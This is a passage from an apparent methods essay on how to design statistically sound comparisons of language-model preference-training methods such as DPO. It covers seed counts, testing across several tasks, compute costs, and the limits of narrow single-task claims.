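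In Li's 20-variant experiment, DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points, so a 2-point margin would require about 23 runs per method, after a correction for small samples. Halving the margin would roughly quadruple that number. The seed bug may have affected the standard deviation, so these figures could be wrong. DPO's three corrected runs had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, which would bring the requirement below the five-run minimum that Knopov and Shvai recommend. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 3.3 points, which would require nearly 50 runs. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with an upper bound made undersized experiments much less common.

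More runs on one benchmark can't show whether the methods perform equally well on others. To support a claim across tasks, a team can test the methods on several benchmarks, average the results across seeds on each one, and treat each benchmark's difference between methods as one observation. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses this approach with ten models in place of tasks, and *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks* (2025) describes a rank-based version of the equivalence test.

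With six tasks, the 90% interval for the average difference extends about 0.82 standard deviations each way. If A's lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 3 points, that is about 2.5 points, so the team can't establish equality within 2 points even if the average lead is exactly zero. Two methods can also be equal on average because large wins on some tasks cancel large losses on others, so a developer with one task would still need to know which method wins on that task.

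### What the design costs and what to cut

Requiring all this from every new method might seem unrealistic, but published comparisons show that the cost varies enormously.

| Study | Scope | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Li | About 240 short runs, up to 7 billion parameters | 235 |
| Mahadik and colleagues | DPO settings for eight models, scored on eleven benchmarks | 11,849 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Eight losses, tuned on several tasks and models | About 15,600 |

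Li puts the cost of that study at about $705, at $3 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the other two would cost about $36,000 and $47,000.

Suppose a team tries nine settings each for the new method, DPO and the nearest rival, and three for supervised training, on each of the six tasks above. It then retrains each of the four methods with five new seeds, for a total of 50 runs per task and 300 overall. Training would cost about $900 at about one GPU-hour per run, as in Li's study, or about $150,000 at the 165 GPU-hours per run that Mahadik and colleagues needed for a 14-billion-parameter model. Online training and scoring would add to both figures.

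Tuning is the best place to start saving compute. If the team uses short runs to choose which two of the nine settings to finish, as described earlier, the whole design falls from 300 runs to about 212. Short runs are suitable for finding promising settings, but they can miss over-optimisation, which often appears late, so a claim that a method resists long training needs complete runs.

Scoring is the next candidate for cuts, since it took 29% of the computing time in Mahadik and colleagues' study. A team can score intermediate checkpoints on fewer prompts and skip benchmarks unrelated to the task. After that, it could drop the online comparison on some tasks and leave out less closely related baselines.

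Using the smallest available model saves a lot of compute, but Mahadik and colleagues warn against using very small models as stand-ins for larger ones. Their 4-billion-parameter model may be a better compromise, since its chat rankings resembled those of the larger models.

If the claim is general, the team should cut seeds before tasks. With $N$ tasks and $n$ seeds per method on each, the standard error of the average lead is

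$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+2s^2/n}{N}}$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the true lead between tasks. Suppose τ is 3 points, $s$ is 2 and the team can afford 12 final runs per method. Two tasks with six seeds each give a standard error of 2.3 points, while six tasks with two seeds each give 1.5. The extra tasks do need their own tuning, and two seeds are too few for a reliable result on any single task.

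### The case for narrow first tests

A new idea tested on only one task can still be worth publishing, as long as the claim is as narrow as the test. A small group may have enough computing time for only one task, and if the idea fails on TL;DR against tuned DPO, testing it on five more would mostly waste that time. Other teams can build more easily on the claim that a method "loses less quality than DPO in long training on TL;DR, with a 1-billion-parameter model" than on the claim that it "mitigates over-optimisation".

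*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) limits its claim to what its comparison tests. It constructs preference pairs in a new way but keeps the ordinary DPO loss, so the comparison with standard DPO isolates the effect of the pairs. It claims only that the choice of pairs and their proportions matter, and makes no claim about loss functions.

Even a narrow test should include tuned DPO, with its early checkpoints and larger values of β, because a single hyperparameter search produces them all. Releasing every setting and score lets another group add a task without repeating the first one.

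However, readers can't simply combine the results of narrow tests afterwards. If six teams each publish a win on a different task, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.031, the same as for one planned study with six wins. But that p-value is valid only if teams that found no advantage would also have published, and they may not have. If only wins are published, six of them could come from twelve attempts with a method no better than DPO.
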